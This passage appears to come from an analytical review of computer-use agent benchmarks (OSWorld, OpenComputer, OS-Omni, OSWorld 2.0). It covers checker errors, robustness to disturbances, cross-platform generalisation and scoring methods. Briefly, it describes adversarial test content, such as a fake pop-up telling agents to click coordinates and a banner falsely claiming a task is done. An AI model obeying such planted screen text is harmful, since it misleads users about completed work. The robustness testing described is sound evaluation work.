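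The 5% figure is only an example. Epoch AI's estimate of 10% can't replace it, because an agent can still pass some invalid tasks. The zoom task is easy to pass, and an agent might happen to choose 12 noon for the car rental. The 93.5% reported for the openJiuwen scaffold also means that at most 6.5% of the tasks were impossible to score on in that run.

### Why the 17.5% rate does not apply to stronger agents

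The audited rate is a share of failures, and stronger agents have different failures, so the rate may not apply to a leading agent. If it did, the result for a reported score of 90% would be $10 \times 0.175$, or less than 2 points.

Suppose a checker rejects a share $f$ of valid results and never passes a bad one. For an agent that really completes a share $p$ of the tasks, the share of fail verdicts that are wrong is

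$$W = \frac{pf}{pf + (1-p)}.$$

If $f$ is 10%, $W$ is 4% for an agent that completes 30% of the tasks, 13% for one that completes 60%, and 47% for one that completes 90%. The checker is equally unreliable in all three cases, but $W$ rises because stronger agents have fewer real failures.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's results may be an example of this. On the leaderboard, it failed about 134 of 361 tasks when limited to 100 steps per task. If the run in *Agentic Reward Modeling* was similar, about a quarter of its fail verdicts were wrong. That is higher than the 17.5% in Dong and colleagues' sample, but the reviewers were different and the run may have had more or fewer than 134 failures.

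OpenAI's re-examination of SWE-bench Verified supports the same conclusion, since more than half of the problems that o3 couldn't solve reliably were faulty. These problems are not a representative sample of the benchmark, because faulty problems are likely to be common among those a strong model keeps failing.

The share could also be lower than the formula gives. The maintainers may have fixed some checkers since the audit. An agent may also have learned which of several valid results the checker accepts, either by practising on the tasks or by getting better at guessing. Something like this must be true of the leading agents, because a checker that rejected 10% of valid results would limit even a perfect agent to a score of 90%.

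The best solution is to repeat the audit for each leading agent. Failures become easier to audit as scores rise, since an agent at 90% has only about 36 and reviewers could examine them all. Checking its 325 passes would take much longer, but a random sample would at least show whether wrong passes are common.

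## What happens when the same tasks are run under changed conditions

In the slide-duplication task, the presentation is already open, nothing else is on the screen and nobody interrupts the agent. On an ordinary office computer, an update notice might cover the slide panel, the user might prefer a dark theme, or the wrong menu might be open. Several research groups have added changes like these to computer tasks and measured how often agents still succeed. Scores usually fell, by anywhere from almost nothing to more than 50 percentage points. Some of the largest drops came from changes that would also have prevented a person from finishing the task.

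### What makes a change fair

A fair change to a task keeps the same goal and leaves the agent a way to reach it within the step limit. For example, adding an update notice to a slide-copying task is fair if the notice appears early enough for the agent to close it and still have the steps to finish.

The checker has to stay valid too. In the slide task, a dark theme for the program would not affect the check, but a new font in the presentation itself could make every correct copy differ from the reference file. An added dialog box that is still open after the agent stops could also intercept the Ctrl+S that OSWorld's script uses to save the file, and the agent would fail despite having done the work.

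The screenshots an agent sees must also match how the machine behaves. Painting a notice onto the screenshot is easier than opening a real window, but the agent can't close a painted notice, because a click on its "OK" button goes to whatever lies underneath.

Researchers comparing several agents should disturb each one in the same way at the same point, since an interruption during a delicate step does more damage than one during a pause. The best check on the design is to have people attempt the changed tasks, because their success shows that the tasks are still solvable. If they also attempt the originals, the difference between their success rates gives an idea of how much harder the change made the tasks in general.

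### Interruptions and faults

OSWorld-Noisy comes closest to meeting these conditions on OSWorld's own tasks. In *ENVS*, Zhou, Zhong and colleagues (2026) kept the tasks and checkers unchanged and wrote 153 small programs that interrupt the agent while it works. Of these, 45 imitate a second person using the computer, for example by taking notes in a text editor, and 99 produce notifications, dialogs and similar distractions. The other nine interfere with the agent's own window, for example by pushing it aside or partly covering it.

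The argument that the tasks remain solvable depends on three rules for the interruption generators: they may type and click only in windows they have opened, they may not touch files that the checker uses, and the agent must be able to recover within a few ordinary actions. In the test, each task gets one interruption, which is the same for every model and timed to leave enough steps for recovery.

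Zhou and colleagues used 300 OSWorld tasks, leaving out 13 that gave unstable results after a reset and 55 that needed a proxy server. The small open model UI-TARS-1.5-7B solved 22.7% of the tasks without interruptions and 20.3% with interruptions, a drop of 2.4 points, or about a tenth of its score.

These are pass@8 figures, though, and they may miss much of the effect of interruptions. Suppose an agent solves a task half the time. Given eight attempts, it will succeed at least once 99.6% of the time. If interruptions halve its success rate per attempt to 25%, it will still succeed at least once 90% of the time. For a user who runs the agent once, the chance of success would fall by 25 percentage points, but pass@8 would fall by only 10.

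Larger losses appear in the work of Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*. They applied nine disturbances to each of OSWorld's 369 tasks and tested nine models, with a limit of 10 steps in the main experiment. UI-TARS-1.5-7B did best, with these results:

| Disturbance | Success rate | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.2% | | |
| Red stars drawn on the screenshot | 23.3% | 0.9 | 4% |
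| Subtitle drawn on the screenshot | 22.8% | 1.5 | 6% |
| One accidental click | 22.5% | 1.7 | 7% |
| No outside network | 22.0% | 2.2 | 9% |
| All windows minimised once | 20.8% | 3.4 | 14% |
| A second application opened | 19.3% | 5.0 | 20% |
| Screenshot shrunk to half size | 11.7% | 12.5 | 52% |
| Screen locked at the start | 10.5% | 13.7 | 57% |
| Pop-up drawn on the screenshot | 10.3% | 13.9 | 58% |

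The model averages 18.1% over the nine disturbances, a drop of 6.1 points, or about 25%, from the undisturbed run. The published average of 18.7% includes the undisturbed run. But nearly three quarters of the total loss comes from the last three rows, and it is doubtful whether any of those three changes is fair.

The pop-up appears only in the screenshot and is not a real window. Its default text tells the agent to click at certain coordinates to install an extension, so it can mislead the agent as well as get in its way. The resolution change also affects only the screenshot, while the desktop stays at 1920 × 1080. Unless the scaffold converts the coordinates, an agent that points at the right button in the half-size screenshot will click halfway between that button and the top left corner of the real screen.

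The locked screen is probably the least fair condition. The prompt for the general-purpose models includes the password, but in Sun and colleagues' example UI-TARS-1.5-7B doesn't have it and keeps trying actions that can't work. The three UI-TARS models scored between 8.3% and 10.5% with the screen locked. An agent can get 8.1% on OSWorld by declaring every task impossible. Many of the models' points may therefore have come from the deliberately impossible tasks.

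Without these three disturbances, UI-TARS-1.5-7B averages 21.8% across the remaining six, 2.4 points below its undisturbed score and the same drop as on OSWorld-Noisy. The exact match is a coincidence, since the two experiments used different step limits and counted success differently, but both results suggest that everyday disturbances lower this model's score by about a tenth. The remaining six disturbances aren't entirely fair either, because cutting the network makes some web tasks impossible.

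The results for general-purpose models are less useful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 4.2% without any disturbance, although it has scored 28.0% on the original OSWorld elsewhere. The short step limit and the prompt probably held it back. Because it started so low, its two-point drop under disturbances is weak evidence of how it handles them.

*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models in five web agents and two phone agents. Six ran on GPT-5.5, and the seventh, Anthropic's computer-use agent, ran on Claude Opus 4.8. The study used 172 web tasks, set on saved copies of websites, and 35 phone tasks. It added 42 kinds of noise, including blurred pages, incoming calls, tiny close buttons and fake search bars. An agent passed a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded within 10 steps, as judged by GPT-5.5. In a trial, its verdicts matched people's in 94% of cases.

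| Agent | Platform | Without noise | With noise | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Operating Computer | Web | 85.6% | 71.4% | 14.2 | 16.6% |
| WebVoyager | Web | 31.3% | 17.9% | 13.4 | 42.9% |
| Mobile-Agent-E | Phone | 40.0% | 25.7% | 14.3 | 35.8% |
| AppAgent | Phone | 40.0% | 8.6% | 31.4 | 78.6% |

The relative drops for the five web agents ranged from 13.8% to 42.9%. Wu and colleagues call these agents "desktop / web", but all the tasks are on websites, so the results may not hold for desktop programs like LibreOffice. On the phone tasks, AppAgent went from 14 solved tasks to three, but the phone results are rough because they come from only 35 tasks.

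Before the main experiment, people attempted a sample of the noisy tasks and completed all of them within 10 steps, so at least those tasks could still be solved by a person within the step limit.

Changes in timing, such as delays and interruptions, caused the largest relative drop in performance, at 35%, and purely visual changes caused the smallest, at 16%. Noise also made the agents less safe. Anthropic's agent avoided unsafe actions in 98.6% of its runs without noise but in only 78.6% with it.

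Noise can also change how an agent completes a task. Wu and colleagues compared the action sequences of agents that succeeded at the same task with and without noise. The number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other averaged 81% of the length of the undisturbed sequence. Noise does not cause all of this difference, because agents wander even without it. In *How GUI Agents Fail*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied eleven models on ordinary phone tasks and found that 51% of successful runs included a detour or a repeated loop.

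### Themes, fonts and page text

A user's choice of theme or language shouldn't affect whether an agent can add milk to a shopping list. *OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests this with six simple apps, including a calendar, a messenger and a to-do list. Each app has eight versions. Besides the default, three change the appearance (a dark theme, a black-and-white theme and a hard-to-read script font) and four change the content. One of these four is in German, and the other three add long, misleading or adversarial descriptions, such as a banner claiming that the task is already complete.

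Seven agents attempted 15 short tasks over more than 10,000 trials. A checker grades each trial by comparing the app's stored data with the desired result, so a new colour or font can't affect the grading.

Kimi-VL, a small open model, had the widest range. It averaged 63% in the version where it did best and 4% where it did worst. Comparing the best and worst of eight versions gives a larger difference than a comparison with the default would. Each agent's average also leaves out tasks it didn't solve in any version.

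Some variation would occur even if the versions were equally hard, because an agent doesn't get the same result every time. Ullrich and colleagues therefore also measured how much results varied when they repeated a task in a single version. For Kimi-VL, Qwen2.5-VL and UI-TARS, the standard deviation across all versions was more than twice as large as within one version, so repetition alone doesn't explain most of the variation.

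No version was hardest for every agent. UI-TARS did worse with the dark theme, while Kimi-VL had the most trouble with German and with adversarial text. When asked to remove a saved place from the map, UI-TARS succeeded in 93% of runs in the default version, 0% in the dark theme and 100% in German. Claude 4 Sonnet forwarded a message correctly in 22% of runs in the default version and 75% in German. The figures for single tasks seem to come from only a few runs each, so they are much less certain than the averages.

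### Starting partway through a task

People often ask for help partway through a task. *WorldGUI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) contains 111 tasks for ten Windows programs and websites, plus 500 variants that begin in a different state. About half of the variants start with something unrelated open, so the agent needs extra steps to get back. In others, part of the task is already done, or there is a small change, such as the wrong tab being open. The researchers checked by hand that every variant could still be solved.

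A small change can cause an agent that follows a fixed plan to fail. For example, if the plan starts by clicking a drop-down menu and the menu is already open, the click closes it.

This is the only experiment here in which people did all the tasks from both the original and the changed start states. Four people with software experience watched a short instructional video once, and the agents received its subtitles. The table combines the published results for the different groups of applications. The agents in the four rows labelled with a model's name use the same scaffold, WorldGUI-Agent, which checks the plan and each action as it goes.

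| Who did the tasks | Original start | Changed start | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91.9% | 83.8% | 8.1 | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 67.6% | 41.0% | 26.6 | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.6% | 31.0% | 27.6 | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 43.2% | 22.2% | 21.0 | 49% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 29.7% | 16.8% | 12.9 | 43% |
| Agent S2 with Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.0% | 31.8% | 13.2 | 29% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 23.4% | 9.8% | 13.6 | 58% |

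Every agent lost more points than the people did. The GPT-5.1 agent did worst on variants that needed extra steps, solving 34% of them. It solved 52% of the variants where part of the work was already done.

### Zoom level and wording

When an agent fails a whole task, it's often unclear whether it misread the screen, misunderstood the instruction or made a bad plan. *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) tested the narrower skill of finding the right control in a single screenshot. Its results are therefore not task success rates, but an agent that clicks the wrong control will often fail the task.

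The researchers took 390 steps from recorded web sessions and changed the page and the instruction independently. Each page has four versions: the original, one with a new style and reordered buttons, one at 70% zoom and one with smaller text. Each instruction either names the control ("Click on 'Submit' button") or describes where it is ("Click on the button above 'Email'"). The researchers reviewed every step by hand and kept it only if, in all four versions, the target was marked correctly, the page looked plausible and the instruction fitted just one control.

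All three models tested have 7 billion parameters and descend from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. These are their results on the original pages:

| Model | Instruction names the control | Instruction gives its position | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9% | 45.0% | 42 | 48% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 91.0% | 35.0% | 56 | 62% |
| GTA1-7B | 92.8% | 65.8% | 27 | 29% |

The visual changes mattered much less. At 70% zoom, accuracy fell by 3 to 8 points, depending on the model and the wording. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have learned where controls usually appear at a fixed scale. They also saw models click where the target would have been at normal size. Each control on the smaller page has only about half its former area, which makes it harder to hit and may also have lowered accuracy, but that wouldn't explain those clicks.

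The new style hardly changed the average accuracy, even though 698 of 4,680 individual results changed across all models and settings, 378 for the worse and 320 for the better. Zooming out changed a similar number, 726, but twice as many got worse as got better. In a paired test, which looks only at results that changed, the drop was significant in nine of twelve comparisons for zoom and in one of twelve for style.

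### Fitted to the familiar test, or just harder?

Human results help show whether an agent's score fell because it relied on familiar details or because the changed tasks were harder for anyone, but comparing the drops in points can mislead. People solved 92% of the original WorldGUI tasks, so most were well within their ability and a little extra difficulty didn't matter. An agent that solves 68% probably barely manages many more of its tasks, so it would fail more of them after the change even if the added difficulty were no greater for it than for a person.

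A rough way to allow for this is to use odds, the number of successes per failure. Assume that a change multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor $r$:

$$\frac{S_{\text{changed}}}{1-S_{\text{changed}}} = r\,\frac{S_{\text{original}}}{1-S_{\text{original}}}$$

On WorldGUI, people's odds of success fell from 11.3 to 5.2, so $r$ is about 0.46. Multiplying the GPT-5.1 agent's odds of 2.08 on the original tasks by 0.46 gives predicted odds of 0.95, or a success rate of 49%. The agent scored 41%. On this estimate, 19 of the 27 points it lost could be due to the tasks being harder in general, and only 8 would need another explanation. Agent S2 scored 32%, above its predicted 27%.

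The estimate is very uncertain, because people failed only nine of the 111 original tasks. If they had failed six, the prediction for the GPT-5.1 agent would be 38%, and if they had failed twelve, it would be 57%. So the human results don't settle whether the agents were unusually fragile, although the drops in percentage points make it look as if they do.

The variants with part of the work already done are more informative, because they should need fewer steps than the originals. Yet the GPT-5.1 agent solved 52% of them, compared with 68% of the originals. This suggests that it had trouble recognising how much of the task was already done. It would help to know how people did on these variants in particular, because an unfamiliar half-finished state could confuse them too.

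Another approach is to compare related models on the same change. UI-TARS-1.5-7B is a Qwen2.5-VL model trained further on about 50 billion tokens, many of them about graphical interfaces. It scores 4 points higher than Qwen2.5-VL-7B when an instruction names the control and 10 points lower when the instruction gives the position. The extra training probably fitted the model to the usual kind of instruction, since any general difficulty of positional instructions can't explain why one score rose and the other fell. GTA1-7B, which builds on UI-TARS with reinforcement learning, reached 65.8% on the positional instructions, so the weakness isn't permanent.

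RealGUINoise tested two phone agents that used the same model. On the same set of tasks, each solved 14 (40%) without noise. Under the same noise, one still solved nine of its 14 and the other only three. The difference must come from their scaffolds or from chance.

A drop in performance in WorldGUI, OpenApps or RealGUINoise can show that an agent is fragile and depends on standard conditions, but it can't show that the agent has overfitted to a particular benchmark. The tasks were probably about as new to the agents in their original form as in their changed form.

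OSWorld-Noisy offers a more direct test, because Zhou and colleagues trained some agents on 86 of its 300 tasks. If this practice made agents fragile, they should lose more points than the untrained model when interrupted. Two agents trained without interruptions, using different methods, lost 2.0 and 3.0 points, while the untrained model lost 2.4, so the agents that had practised on the test couldn't be identified from their losses. This fits the earlier results with maze-playing agents, since an agent that remembers how to solve an OSWorld task can close a pop-up and carry on.

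### Does training under changed conditions help?

Zhou and colleagues also trained agents with interruptions, keeping 24 of the 153 generators for the test so that the agents hadn't met those interruptions before. The results depended on the training method:

| Training method | Interruptions in training | Test without interruptions | Test with interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 22.7% | 20.3% |
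| ENVS | No | 30.3% | 28.3% |
| ENVS | Yes | 29.0% | 29.0% |
| ARPO | No | 26.7% | 23.7% |
| ARPO | Yes | 22.3% | 21.7% |

ENVS searches for successful action sequences, confirms them with OSWorld's checker and trains the model to imitate them. Adding interruptions to this training closed the gap between the agent's scores on the interrupted and undisturbed tests, but mostly by lowering the undisturbed score. Compared with an agent trained without interruptions, it completed two more tasks on the interrupted test and four fewer on the undisturbed one. Training with interruptions also helped the model keep some of its other visual skills, since it did at least as well as the other agent on all twelve tests of those skills.

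With ARPO, a form of reinforcement learning, interruptions in training made the agent worse on both tests, possibly because they make successful attempts rarer and so give the agent less to learn from.

Sun and colleagues report better results for an agent that combines training under visual disturbances with an "onlooker", a model that watches for unexpected changes. Its success rate exceeded that of UI-TARS-1.5-7B by 3.6 points without disturbances and by an average of 4.2 points with them. For seven of the nine disturbances, the gain was between 0.8 and 4.0 points, so most of the improvement was in general ability rather than in handling disturbances.

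The two larger gains came with pop-ups (11.2 points) and the locked screen (9.7). The agent may have practised with the same kind of pop-up in training. With the locked screen, the onlooker reported the problem and the agent then worked in a repaired environment. Reporting a fault is useful, but the agent didn't complete those tasks under the original conditions. The researchers also drew their 128 training tasks from the benchmark itself, so some of the general improvement may not carry over to other tasks.

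In the GUI-Perturbed experiments, training on altered pages didn't help. Wang and colleagues trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on 6,500 steps with changed styles, zoom levels or text sizes, and accuracy fell slightly on average whichever changes they used. With about 25,000 steps, it fell further. But training on 25,000 examples from ordinary interface datasets also made the model worse, so the training method may be more responsible than the altered pages. The researchers adjusted only 0.042% of the model's parameters, and adjusting more of them might give a different result.

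### Do stronger agents lose less?

The WorldGUI results for a single scaffold are the best evidence on this, because only the model changes. The success rate on the original tasks was 30% with Gemini 2.0 and 68% with GPT-5.1. The stronger models also solved more of the changed tasks, but the relative loss in success rate hardly differed between models. It was 43% for the weakest model and 39% for the strongest, with the other two slightly higher.

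In RealGUINoise, whether stronger agents lose less under noise depends on whether the loss is measured in points or as a share of the starting score. Self-Operating Computer fell about 14 points from 86%, and WebVoyager fell about the same amount from 31%, so the stronger agent lost a much smaller share. But OpenManus scored lower than Self-Operating Computer without noise and had a slightly smaller relative drop, so a high score on undisturbed tasks doesn't guarantee a small loss.

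For someone choosing an agent, the success rate under realistic disturbances matters more than either kind of drop. Self-Operating Computer solved 71% of the noisy tasks, more than twice as many as WebVoyager solved without noise.

There is least evidence about the agents at the top of the OSWorld leaderboard. In both experiments that disturbed OSWorld's own tasks, even the best agent solved fewer than a third of them under normal conditions. Neither experiment tested an agent that solves 86% or 90%, and such an agent might recover from a pop-up without difficulty.

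## Whether success carries over to new tasks, applications and platforms

An agent that remembers how to solve an OSWorld task can often still solve it in a dark theme or after closing a pop-up, but that memory helps much less on a new task. Several groups have written new sets of computer tasks, and some agents do far worse on them than on OSWorld. In *OpenComputer*, released in May 2026, the small open model GUI-OWL-1.5-8B completed 5.7% of the tasks, compared with its published score of 52.3% on OSWorld-Verified. GPT-5.4 completed 68.3%, not far below its 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified.

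GUI-OWL's result looks like overfitting, but OpenComputer's tasks cover more applications, are probably harder, and run in a different scaffold, any of which could lower a score.

### A thousand new tasks in 33 applications

OpenComputer used AI agents to write 1,000 tasks, along with their starting files and checkers. The tasks cover 33 desktop applications, including browsers, office programs, the 3D modelling program Blender and the reference manager Zotero. One Zotero task is to create a collection called Papers, with a collection called Vision inside it and one called Object Detection inside Vision. The checker reads Zotero's database to see whether each collection exists and is in the right place. A task has 6.9 checks on average, and an agent must pass all of them to complete it.

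The checkers seem reliable. Their verdicts matched human judgments in 113 of 120 sampled runs, so checker errors are unlikely to explain a fall from 52% to 6%.

The table shows the seven models with scores on both benchmarks. The last column is each model's odds of success on OpenComputer divided by its odds on OSWorld-Verified. GPT-5.4, for example, has 3.00 successes per failure on OSWorld-Verified and 2.15 on OpenComputer, so its ratio is 0.72.

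| Model | OSWorld-Verified | OpenComputer | Drop in points | Share of odds kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | 68.3% | 6.7 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73.1% | 58.8% | 14.3 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.5% | 64.4% | 8.1 | 0.69 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 56.2% | 32.3% | 23.9 | 0.37 |
| GUI-OWL-1.5-8B | 52.3% | 5.7% | 46.6 | 0.06 |
| EvoCUA-8B | 46.1% | 10.9% | 35.2 | 0.14 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 41.8% | 7.8% | 34.0 | 0.12 |

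The researchers conclude that several of the open models generalise poorly from one benchmark to another. However, they favoured multi-step tasks from the upper half of their difficulty scale and rejected short or trivial ones. They also give no success rate for people, so their results don't show how much harder the new tasks are than OSWorld's. The OSWorld-Verified scores are published figures from various scaffolds, while the researchers ran the OpenComputer tests themselves.

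### Separating difficulty from overfitting

A simple model shows why one agent's drop is hard to interpret. Let $\theta_i$ be the general ability of agent $i$, let $d$ be the difficulty of a test, and let $m_i$ be the advantage the agent has on the old test because it has adapted to those particular tasks. On a logarithmic scale of odds, its results are

$$\text{old}_i = \theta_i - d_{\text{old}} + m_i, \qquad \text{new}_i = \theta_i - d_{\text{new}}.$$

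Its loss is therefore

$$\text{old}_i - \text{new}_i = m_i + (d_{\text{new}} - d_{\text{old}}).$$

An agent's drop in score from the old test to the new one is the sum of overfitting and extra difficulty, and one agent's scores can't separate the two. The difficulty term can be estimated by having people take both tests, or brought close to zero by matching the tests carefully. Alternatively, if a second agent $k$ takes both tests, the difference between the two agents' drops in score is $m_i - m_k$, because the difficulty term cancels. This is why it is informative when two agents have equal scores on the old test and different scores on the new one.

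The new test's extra difficulty cancels out only if it is the same for both agents, which is doubtful when the agents are very different. A large model may have learned Blender from its training data while a small one didn't. The small model's score would then drop more on OpenComputer even if neither had been trained on any OSWorld task.

The values in the last column of the OpenComputer table range from 0.06 to 0.72, so extra difficulty that affected every model equally can't explain the results. Model size probably explains much of the variation, since the three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters lost the most.

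Size is less of a problem when comparing only GUI-OWL, Qwen-3.5-9B and EvoCUA. On OSWorld-Verified, GUI-OWL is 10.5 points ahead of Qwen-3.5-9B and 6.2 ahead of EvoCUA. This lead didn't carry over to OpenComputer, where GUI-OWL is behind both. The three models' success rates on OpenComputer are too low to differ much, but the average share of checks passed gives the same order: 38.1% for EvoCUA, 31.7% for Qwen-3.5-9B and 27.8% for GUI-OWL.

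If GUI-OWL had kept 0.13 of its odds of success, like the other two, it would have scored about 12%. On this estimate, other small models shared about 40 points of GUI-OWL's 47-point loss, and about 7 points are specific to GUI-OWL. Those 7 points could come from adaptation to OSWorld or from a scaffold that suited it badly. The shared loss could also include some overfitting, since developers sometimes train small models on OSWorld's tasks.

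On the 343 tasks that an agent could also do from a command line, the frontier models GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 75.2% and 73.0% using the mouse and keyboard, almost the same as their scores on OSWorld-Verified. If these scores come from the same runs as the overall results, the two models completed about 65% and 60% of the other 657 tasks, so their lower overall scores came from programs that are hard to operate from a terminal.

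These results suggest that GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 have skills that work on new tasks in some kinds of program but are weaker in others. A model that had mainly memorised OSWorld's tasks should have done worse on all the new ones, including those 343.

### New Linux tasks with a human baseline

The best match for OSWorld is part of *OS-Omni*, a much broader benchmark released in November 2026. Shen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on its 300 new tasks. Windows, Ubuntu Linux, macOS, iOS, Android and the web have 48 tasks each, and the other 12 tasks combine a desktop computer with an Android phone. The researchers also gave the tasks to people who had basic software skills and had not seen the tasks before.

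The Linux tasks run on Ubuntu, as OSWorld's do. People completed 74.6% of them, compared with 72.4% of the original OSWorld tasks. They took about three and a half minutes per task on average, while the median on OSWorld was about two minutes. So the Linux tasks seem about as hard for people as OSWorld's, though perhaps slightly longer.

Shen and colleagues describe a much larger difference in length, with people averaging 67.5 steps per task across the platforms and 15 on OSWorld. But their testers took about 201 seconds per task, or three seconds per step, compared with seven or eight seconds per step on OSWorld. The two studies may have counted steps differently, so time is probably the better guide to task length.

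Claude Opus 5.5 solved 85.4% of the 48 new Linux tasks, GPT-6 Astra 89.6% and Gemini 4 Argon 95.8%. Yutori reports that the top two scores on the OSWorld-Verified leaderboard in August were 90.2% and 86.0%. The leaderboard lists earlier systems, so this comparison doesn't directly measure any model's generalisation gap, and with so few tasks a gap of several points could go unnoticed. But if frontier models owed a large part of their OSWorld scores to remembered tasks, they should have done much worse on the new ones.

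### Strong on Linux, weak on Apple's systems

The same models did badly on some other platforms:

| Platform | People | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | Best model minus people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 74.6% | 89.6% | 85.4% | 95.8% | +21.2 |
| Web | 76.9% | 87.5% | 70.8% | 81.3% | +10.6 |
| Android | 72.6% | 77.1% | 81.3% | 66.7% | +8.7 |
| Desktop with phone | 83.3% | 58.3% | 83.3% | 50.0% | 0.0 |
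| Windows | 78.4% | 66.7% | 62.5% | 58.3% | −11.7 |
| macOS | 79.8% | 50.0% | 54.2% | 39.6% | −25.6 |
| iOS | 75.2% | 33.3% | 41.7% | 18.8% | −33.5 |

While building the benchmark, annotators compared how many steps a person would need on each platform and revised tasks to reduce large differences. People's success rates on the six single platforms are all between 72% and 80%. Gemini 4 Argon's success rate varies from 96% on Linux to 19% on iOS, so general task difficulty can't be the main reason for this gap.

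A likely explanation is that developers train models more on some platforms than on others. They can run thousands of copies of Linux, Android or a browser cheaply, but macOS and iOS tasks require Apple hardware. The three platforms where the best model beat people also have well-known public benchmarks, but Windows has one too, so benchmarks alone don't explain the pattern.

Another possibility is that the models had trouble with the controls. The iPhone tasks involve picker wheels and on-screen keyboards, and the scaffold uses different software to send actions to the phone than to the desktop. Shen and colleagues found errors caused by dialogs, slow-loading applications and missed confirmation steps, but didn't measure how much these contributed on each platform.

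A model that solves new Linux tasks but struggles on macOS has failed to generalise across platforms. This isn't overfitting to a test set, since the model has learned more than the answers to a fixed list of tasks. The distinction matters little to someone who wants an agent for a Mac, because in both cases an OSWorld score poorly predicts how well the agent will work for them.

The weaker models' results are harder to trust. Qwen 3.8 27B solved none of the 48 Linux tasks, and Qwen 3.8 9B solved none of the 300 tasks. Qwen-3.5-27B, an older model of the same size as the first, scored 56.2% on OSWorld-Verified and 32.3% on OpenComputer, so it would be surprising if its successor couldn't complete a single Linux task. A mismatch between the model and the scaffold, such as an action format that the model hadn't learned, seems a more likely cause. Without other tests of the same model, someone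 could easily mistake its score of zero for extreme overfitting.

Some failures clearly come from the agent. In a simulated online bank, one agent submitted the same transfer twice. In a travel application, another made five confirmed bookings but duplicated one and left out another. Both agents could operate the software, but they did not keep track of which actions they had already taken.

### Workflows that take an hour or more

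This kind of mistake matters more in long tasks, which make up almost all of XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). In one task, the agent has to submit an expense claim. It follows a PDF guide, finds receipts in an email account, matches them to bank records and looks up an employee number in an earlier claim. While it works, a new email changes one of the details. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user, who is played by another AI model.

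Claude Opus 4.8, the best agent at the June 2026 launch, completed 20.6% of the 108 tasks, compared with 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified. By a rough calculation, the difference in task length could explain the whole gap.

The median task takes a person about 48 times as long, so suppose that it consisted of 48 ordinary OSWorld tasks in a row, that the agent had to get all of them right, and that it succeeded on each independently with probability 0.835. Its chance of finishing would be

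$$0.835^{48} \approx 0.0002,$$

or about 0.02%. To finish 20.6% of the time, it would need to succeed on about 97% of the parts. The calculation is too pessimistic, because a long workflow isn't a string of unrelated tasks, an agent can correct earlier mistakes, and some of its OSWorld failures come from faulty tests. But it shows that even a very low score on long tasks is compatible with skills that carry over perfectly well.

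Results within OSWorld 2.0 also point to length. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in this comparison completed more than 10% of those that take between 137 and 163 minutes, and none completed any that take longer. (Even the shorter group is far longer than a typical OSWorld task, so it can't serve as a matched comparison.)

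XLANG Lab found that agents carried out individual actions well. They failed because they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and didn't check their work. OSWorld tests few of these skills. In the original benchmark, the instructions told agents not to ask questions.

OSWorld 2.0 has no published human success rate. Two annotators completed each task to check that it was feasible, and the team revised or removed tasks that weren't. This makes it likely that a skilled person can do the tasks but, unlike the human baselines for OSWorld and OS-Omni, it doesn't show how often an ordinary user would succeed.

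### Do the rankings hold on long tasks?

The strongest models rank in the same order on OSWorld-Verified and OSWorld 2.0. R&D World (2026) lists OSWorld-Verified scores of 85.0% for Claude Fable 5, 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 78.7% for GPT-5.5. On OSWorld 2.0, they earned 66.1%, 54.8% and 49.5% of the available credit.

Kimi K2.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are almost level on OSWorld-Verified, at 73.1% and 72.5%, but Sonnet was 5.6 points ahead on OpenComputer. On OSWorld 2.0, Sonnet earned 41.5% of the credit and Kimi 22.1%, though Sonnet completed only nine tasks to Kimi's five.

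Both new benchmarks therefore put Sonnet ahead, which suggests that OSWorld-Verified overstates Kimi's ability relative to Sonnet's. Kimi may have adapted more closely to OSWorld's tasks, or it may just be worse at long tasks, which would explain why the gap is much wider on OSWorld 2.0. The two models also ran under unequal conditions on OSWorld 2.0. Sonnet used Anthropic's own computer-use tool and produced about three times as much text per task as Kimi, at a cost of about $22 compared with $7.

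### Partial and binary scores

Scores of 62.6% and 73.0% on OSWorld 2.0 have appeared since the launch, but these are partial scores, so they can't be compared with the 20.6%.

OSWorld 2.0 grades each task against about 27 checkpoints on average, and some count for more than others. Let $s_i$ be the share of the credit that an agent earns on task $i$, from 0 to 1. *RSIAgent* (2026) writes the two scores for $N$ tasks as

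$$\text{Partial} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i, \qquad \text{Binary} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{s_i = 1\}.$$

The term $\mathbf{1}\{s_i=1\}$ equals 1 if the agent earned full credit and 0 otherwise. An agent that earned 95% of the credit on every task would have a partial score of 95% and a binary score of 0%. The binary score is closer to what OSWorld-Verified measures, so it is the score to use when comparing the two benchmarks.

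Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) noted in September that the official leaderboard had not changed since 25 June. Newer results come from developers and from Snorkel AI, which supported the benchmark and keeps its own leaderboard. Steel.dev collects published scores and records who ran each test and under what conditions. The table combines these sources.

| System | Binary | Partial | Who ran the test |
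|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | XLANG Lab |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI |
| Simular Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | Simular |
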